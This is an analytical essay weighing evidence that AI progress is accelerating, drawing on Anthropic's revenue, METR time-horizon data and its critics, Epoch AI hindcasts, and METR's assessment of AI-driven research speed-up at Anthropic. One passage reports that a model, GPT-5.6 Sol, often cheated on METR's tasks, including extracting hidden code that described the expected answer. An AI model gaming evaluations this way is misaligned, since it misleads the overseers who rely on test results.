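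Critics add that professional investors have seen the same revenue and don't expect the trend to continue. If investors expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $9 trillion in 2029, the company would be worth $4.6 trillion today, even if they valued it at only one year's revenue and discounted that by 25% a year. The top of its planned IPO price range valued it at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In early December the shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

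This is good evidence of what investors believe, but they have underestimated Anthropic before. In December 2025 they valued it at $183 billion, less than a fifth of its valuation five months later. Defenders also argue that revenue is harder to dismiss as hype than share prices are, because people who use AI every day probably know whether it helps them. That seems right, but AI can help them without being general.

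Current revenue is about an eighth of the lowest threshold that defenders propose. Even by their own argument, that is too low to show that general AI is near, but they have said in advance what level would count as evidence.

### The bets

In spring 2026 one critic offered several bets against the extrapolation, with nominal stakes going to charity. The critic would win the main bet if Anthropic's run rate was below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. To reach that level from $81 billion, the run rate would have to grow 2.5-fold in seven months, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is faster than it has grown since late May.

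The critic also offered to bet that the run rate wouldn't reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching it would take 54% growth in two months, a pace of more than 13-fold a year. The critic offered a third bet on booked revenue. Extrapolation gave $70–80 billion for one of the first two quarters of 2027, more than four times the figure for the third quarter of 2026, but the critic expected significantly less.

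None of these dates had passed by early December 2026, but the critic was likely to be right about all three. This wouldn't settle the larger dispute. If both companies tripled their revenue every year from then on, Anthropic's would reach about $154 billion in June 2027 and the critic would win the main bet, but the companies' combined revenue would still pass $1 trillion in less than two years.

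### What revenue adds to capability data

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Developers can train a model to do well on a test, but it is harder to make customers keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago, according to AI Central, so most of its revenue growth comes from buyers who had already tried the product. The number of customers who paid at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to about 11,900.

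Revenue is price times quantity, so it can grow faster or slower than usage. If the price of a given level of performance falls by two thirds while usage grows ninefold, revenue only triples. When computing power is scarce, prices can rise, and revenue can grow even if usage doesn't. Todd reports that the price of computing power rose about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

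Todd also doubted that Anthropic could keep up its first-quarter growth, because there wasn't enough computing power. When a company sells all the capacity it has, its revenue depends partly on how many chips it can get. A forecaster who treats compute growth and revenue growth as separate signs of progress is therefore counting some of the same growth twice.

Companies could also be increasing revenue by selling below cost. This now seems to be a minor problem for Anthropic. It earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS, and its operating loss was about 3% of revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that expensive short-term computing contracts were a main cause of that loss. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, almost as much as its annual revenue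 run rate. Much of this may pay for research and new capacity, so the figure doesn't show whether OpenAI sells its products at a loss.

Some of the money circulates within the industry. Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and sell Claude to their own customers. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. When Anthropic spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's chips, the supplier's revenue goes up but Anthropic's does not. These deals therefore mainly weaken arguments that count the revenue of cloud and chip companies as further evidence of demand.

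Anthropic's revenue would be partly circular if its customers were AI companies spending their investors' money. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Some revenue also comes from rivals who pay for Claude's answers to train their own models, and Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

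A single company's revenue also depends on how good its models are compared with its rivals'. Forlini links OpenAI's stalled revenue partly to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model, at a time when Google's new Neon model was gaining users. Even if every developer's models improved at the same rate, customers could switch companies because of price or reliability. Combining companies' revenue removes some of this effect, but the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out Google, so a switch to Gemini looks like a fall in demand for AI.

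## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem, because customers who switch companies don't change what any model can do. The best-known test results are METR's time horizons. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is a little over 14 doublings in seven years, or about one every six months.

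### One series, several growth rates

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The last column of the table extends each new trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work.

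| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks | Reaches 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The rates for shorter periods are less certain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the new trend since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024.

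Part of the speed-up comes from the change in tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early values and higher late values make the trend steeper. Estimated yearly growth since 2024 rose from 10-fold to 17-fold, although METR tested mostly the same models.

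In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and put the 50% point too high for strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The long-run growth rates hardly changed. Using METR's results file, with data up to April 2026, Poleg's *Old/New* reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

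### Near the top of the scale

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and it was running out of them. None of its 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and only five were 16 hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker, who said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours (its value before the correction) to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis matter too:

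| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| None (corrected estimate) | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7.2 hours |
| Use another reasonable success curve | As low as about 8 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, but very uncertain |

The second row looks paradoxical because the model gets credit for extra successes, yet its time horizon falls. METR's formula assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very easy task, but models occasionally do. A few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Without them, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

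Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. That month it reported "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced in April but not released to the public.

A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

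Longer tasks would extend the scale, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do a task that long.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

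### The Wharton study

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported an approaching plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to 50% time horizon against release date for the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so if the curve was right, the monthly gain in time horizon had been shrinking for eight months when the paper appeared.

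They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In a second model, the time horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r are S-curves, and the boost applies only to models trained to reason at length before answering. Estimates from METR's data put the inflection point of the base curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. In this account, the gains from larger models and more data were fading when reasoning became the source of growth. Once the gains from reasoning level off too, growth ends unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

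To support this account, they proved a theorem about a simpler product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and α ≥ 2

Up to x = 0, f stays within a factor of 5 of an exponential with growth rate k. After the last midpoint it lies between ¼ and 1, so it has levelled off. In between it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

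The slope of the logarithm of this expression is k − x/α, so the growth rate falls by about 1 each time x passes a midpoint. With two components, the growth rate starts at 2, drops to about 1 when the first component levels off, and reaches zero when the second does.

The growth rate of this product can only fall, while the growth rate METR measured rose after 2024. Growth can speed up in the model Ge and colleagues fitted, because the factor 1 + γ₂ · r(d) stays close to 1 at first and rises quickly later. The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it doesn't describe the pattern in METR's data very well.

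### How the error measure decides the fit

Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve with the smallest squared difference between predicted and measured time horizons. They don't name the unit, but the size of their errors implies minutes. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a prediction of half the measured value has the same error for every model. In minutes, the squared error of such a prediction is about 7 for GPT-4 (measured horizon 5.4 minutes) and about 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes).

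They don't state the ceiling of their curve either, but a curve with the same midpoint, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an initial doubling time of 82 days comes close to their fit. The table compares this approximation with METR's estimates on the old tasks.

| Model | Measured, minutes | S-curve, minutes | Wrong by a factor of | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 0.03 | 0.0000007 | 50,000 | 0.001 |
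| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 26 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 | 62 | 1.1 | 38 |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 83 | 1.1 | 130 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 132 | 1.05 | 36 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 | 169 | 1.02 | 18 |

The S-curve implies that GPT-2 had a time horizon of about 40 millionths of a second instead of two seconds, but this adds almost nothing to the total error. Underestimating o3's time horizon by 12% adds over 100,000 times as much. The models from 2019 to 2023, which provide most of the evidence for long-run exponential growth, therefore have almost no effect on the fit, and the curve follows the last few models closely.

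Those last few estimates are also the least precise in minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, and the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate to 214 minutes, above the ceiling of the S-curve. Measuring errors in minutes makes sense if all that matters is how many minutes a forecast is off by. Measuring them in logarithms is better for finding the shape of the trend, because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon.

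Ge and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the model with separate base and reasoning curves, and 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. But METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in logarithms, so it was bound to look worse when errors are measured in minutes.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their base-and-reasoning model has more parameters than METR's. They say their assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply needs much more testing, and that they left out other sources of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their curves as an alternative to it, not as a rigorous forecast. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*,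 has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" but keeps the disclaimer about forecasting.

Some evidence against the single S-curve already existed when the study appeared. In December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes (about 4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, well above the curve's ceiling of about 3.5 hours, though the interval was wide enough that the difference could have been due to chance. Eleven days after the date on the study, METR added Opus 4.6 with an estimate of 12 hours, which is 3.4 times the ceiling. Even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. The 16-hour estimate for Mythos Preview is at least 4.6 times the ceiling.

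These results are weaker evidence against the base-and-reasoning model, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off. Opus 4.6 was far above that exponential too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and doubling every 196 days would have raised it to about 3.4 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out. So both curves were too low in early 2026. It is still unclear whether growth slowed after July.

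### Testing curves on later models

Hindcasts are a fairer way to compare curves. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran them on four measures of capability: its own index (the ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early models and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months. For the ECI, the first test used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI then added one data point to the early data and repeated the test. It also tried four ways of choosing the data points, such as including only record-setting models or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and removed small parts of the data to see whether a different curve would perform best.

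Three of the four measures showed that progress had sped up. Across those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that came within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and more computing power for each answer.

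WeirdML was the exception and showed no sign of acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Models can't use outside tools in this test, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The measures that show progress speeding up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Their agreement is good evidence that a new training method worked in those fields, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

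None of the eight curves was an S-curve, and several could bend only upward. A pair of straight lines could have shown a slowdown, but the study mainly compared steady progress with accelerating progress, so it didn't directly test the plateau that Ge and colleagues proposed.

It also doesn't settle whether progress sped up once, as the pair of straight lines implies, or is still speeding up, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The choice greatly affects long forecasts. METR (2026) notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, which is partly based on METR's data, changing how much shorter each doubling time is than the last can move the predicted arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

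Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The two findings may be compatible, because a fit with two connected lines can't show a jump. Suppose the ECI was rising by 7.5 points a year, then jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and rose by 14 points a year afterwards. If the steeper line is extended backwards, it meets the older one 3/(14 − 7.5) = 0.46 years before the jump, or about five and a half months. A connected fit would put the break near that date, even though the trend didn't change until September.

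### Two jumps, read as they happened

At least part of the apparent acceleration in the result METR published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was probably noise. Some observers concluded from the result that growth had sped up again, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% time horizon didn't show the same acceleration. On that chart, Opus 4.6 was roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Its 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which suggests an unusually shallow success curve. A few failures on short tasks can cause that, as METR's test with the easy tasks shows.

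In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was well above the trend of the company's earlier models on its own version of the ECI, which it calculated from public and internal tests. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used that result to estimate the model's time horizon before METR had published an estimate.

Anthropic had measured the change in slope from two starting points. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. The post took the larger figure. It assumed that time horizons had been doubling every three months and would speed up by the same factor, to one doubling every 0.7 months. The two months between the models would then hold 2/0.7, or 2.86, doublings:

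12 hours × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

If time horizons then doubled every month, they would pass 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. According to the post, this was not likely, and Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

The estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview was too high, since METR's interval for an early version of the model ended at 55 hours. The 80% horizon, which gives a steadier comparison, rose from 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 to 186 minutes for Mythos Preview, or 1.4 doublings. The final version may have been somewhat better than the one METR tested, but it would have needed twice as many doublings to match the forecast.

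Most of the error came from the slope. A break at Opus 4.6 leaves only one later model, so the new slope depends entirely on that model's score. In the post, scores read off Anthropic's chart show a gain of 7 or 8 points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points correspond to one doubling, so this gain is 1.4 to 1.6 doublings and implies a time horizon of 32 to 36 hours, inside METR's interval. The jump was informative, but converting it into a yearly rate and then back into doublings exaggerated it.

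The jump didn't start a new trend either. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. By September 2026 the record ECI score was still rising by about 14 points a year, as before. Anthropic had said at the time of the jump that it didn't know whether the change in slope would continue.

### Objections to the measure itself

METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans, so all these curves depend on its human timings. Witkin calculates in *Against the METR graph* that the original study had only about three successful human timings per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly.

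But the pay scheme included bonuses for speed. For a task that took people four hours on average at $50 an hour, working an hour longer earned another $50, while finishing faster than everyone else earned an extra $200. Other choices lengthen or shorten the measured times. METR says the best engineers would be faster than the people it hired, which makes its task lengths too long. But it also ignores failed attempts, and counting them would make the lengths longer.

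METR's main reply is that its growth rate is more reliable than its estimate for any one model. If METR had overestimated how long each task takes humans by a factor of 2, every true time horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length affects the growth rate. If METR overestimated human times for the longest tasks by a factor of 2 compared with the shortest, one of the 14 doublings since 2019 would come from that error, and the true doubling time would be about 211 days instead of 196.

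This reply is weaker for the trend since 2024, which contains only about six doublings, so the same error would lengthen the doubling time from 89 to about 107 days. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern, because most of the longest tasks have no human timings. The evidence for seven years of exponential growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much that growth has sped up.

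Other critics say there are too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic success curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR replies that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals imply, because the models' estimates share some errors. One of its researchers, quoted in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, says METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. That was enough to measure a trend over several years but not over a few months.

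Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some answers, since about a third of the tasks in METR's largest source had public solutions. METR later checked this by leaving out tasks it had made public, which were about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mostly because the tasks left out included a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. This check can't rule out that a model had seen similar problems elsewhere, but memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

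The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the measure in 2025. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus later objected to its 50% success rate, arguing that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a chart of 50% success can't show whether reliability is improving. If METR's formula held at every success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours at 50% would shrink to about 5 minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%.

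METR doesn't publish such figures because its data can't support them. It would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99% horizon, and if 2% of those tasks were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. In its formula, this holds only if the success curve stays equally steep. The shallow curve for Opus 4.6 shows that the 50% horizon and horizons at higher success rates can diverge for at least one model, so Marcus is right that fast growth at 50% doesn't guarantee equally fast progress in reliability.

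The objection most relevant to convergence arguments is that the tasks are too artificial. They are tidy enough for a program to score, they don't involve other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR's first study rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they shared the difficulties of real work. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result.

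METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and says that a model's time horizon doesn't mean people can hand it all work of that length. It has also found that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, though the trends it has measured in other fields are similarly exponential. A low score on messy tasks in early 2025 doesn't show how fast models were improving at them. But the gap between clean and messy tasks matters if the expected phase shift depends on AI that can choose research directions, because models lacked that kind of judgement on METR's new tasks.

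Results from real work suggest that the gap is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths inside OpenAI are growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

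## Evidence from inside AI companies on whether progress sped up in 2026

Naam's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. METR examined Anthropic from the inside and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because it was using AI to do the research. If METR is right, the feedback loop behind many convergence arguments has begun to affect measured progress.

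### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR staff also saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

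The main published number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

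METR's overall estimate, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace, and its team disagreed somewhat.

METR's estimate is almost the same as the 1.86-fold speed-up since late 2025 that Anthropic calculated in April. METR included about six more months of models, so the agreement is a partial test of Anthropic's result on new data, though both calculations include Mythos Preview.

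Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The tests are also becoming too easy. When a model's score rises from 98% to 99%, its odds of success roughly double, from 49 to 1 to 99 to 1, with just one more correct answer in a hundred. Doubling the odds from a score of 50% takes 17 more correct answers. Because the index is built on odds, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can move it a lot when scores are near 100%.

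Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also doubts its baseline, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's true pace in those years was a quarter higher than the index showed, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

### Catching up, or moving the frontier

A company's progress can speed up because it is catching up with its rivals, even if the industry's best models improve no faster than before. Todd raised this possibility after Anthropic's jump in the spring, because the company had been behind on the ECI. Naam thinks catching up accounts for much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models.

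If the two indexes have similar scales, Anthropic would have had to start more than a year behind the public frontier for catching up to explain the whole speed-up. Its index rose by about 15.5 points a year before the break and 1.9 times as fast, or about 29 points a year, afterward. The record ECI score was rising by 14 points a year, so Anthropic would have gained about 15 points on the frontier in one year, or 13 months' worth of frontier progress.

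METR's data include models that Anthropic hadn't released, which complicates the comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. If Anthropic was six months behind in October 2025 and its internal models are now seven months ahead of the public frontier, that would also account for the 13 months. Part of such a lead would be normal, because AI companies usually have better models internally than the ones they sell.

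Adding unreleased models also requires dating every model the same way. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 points a year, and it releases each one three months after training it. An analyst who used release dates for the older models and training dates for the newest would find that the latest 15 points took nine months instead of twelve. The rate of progress would appear to have risen by a third even though it was constant.

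When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the second case, comparisons with other developers would be unfair to Anthropic, but its own growth rate could still be accurate.

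The acceleration is easier to dispute with public models alone. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single step up at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders will be able to check once Anthropic releases models as good as its internal ones. If the acceleration is real and lasting, Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's own index should also rise much faster than they did before October 2025.

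### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without that contribution the pace would be 1.2 times what it was before. METR calls the 80% share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. If training compute had grown fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed a great deal to progress in both periods, but it couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second.

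Outsiders had suspected that Anthropic's compute was above trend. Todd noted in the spring that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that Anthropic had made it about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also considered this possible, but couldn't find reliable estimates. METR saw the company's own figures, so its finding deserves more weight. An unusually large training run could still explain part of the jump in the spring, even if compute growth over the whole year was normal.

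Training compute is only one input to research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs probably accounts for much of the speed-up, but they don't determine how much of it is due to AI.

The two explanations overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude on research tasks, an economist can count the spending as a larger input, while METR can count the same work as a contribution from AI. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more staff and chips. Separating the explanations would require estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had spent the same money without using AI in its research.

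METR was initially sceptical of a large acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report, explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. METR later changed its mind, which makes it less likely that its staff simply found what they had expected.

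Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

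Even a 12-fold gain in labour productivity could speed up research by much less than 12 times. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, a 12-fold gain speeds up research by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, and a fourfold gain by a factor of about 1.6.

The self-reported productivity gains are probably too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic values its AI as much as it would value having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

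In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

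A staff survey can also make AI's effect look too small. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used one to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

### Why Anthropic's published figures were lower

Anthropic's public claim in August was more modest. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of that month's Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also said it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

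The private version was closer to METR's view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. However, the company also wrote that an overall figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

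In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model) estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, which left open whether the pace had doubled. The table compares these figures with later ones.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of that report | Just below 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
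| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 |

Infobae explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The difference could easily be noise, since 1.7 is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The August figure also has a different baseline. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its old pace with the added AI contribution and 1.2 times without it, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". The true figure would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025.

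METR still thinks the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

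Anthropic's research automation index measures how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude "led". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised.

The index could rise this steeply while research sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that this kind of assistance was the main source of the speed-up. So better assistants could also speed up research while the index stayed flat.

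Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the assumed curve. If we take the February figure as 1% and extend a straight line through the August figure, Claude leads half the work in February 2027. If instead the odds of Claude leading a piece of work keep growing at the same exponential rate, it reaches half in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that Claude took over the easiest work first.

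### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic left METR's main conclusions in place but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. METR could disclose that it had relied on this evidence, but not what it was.

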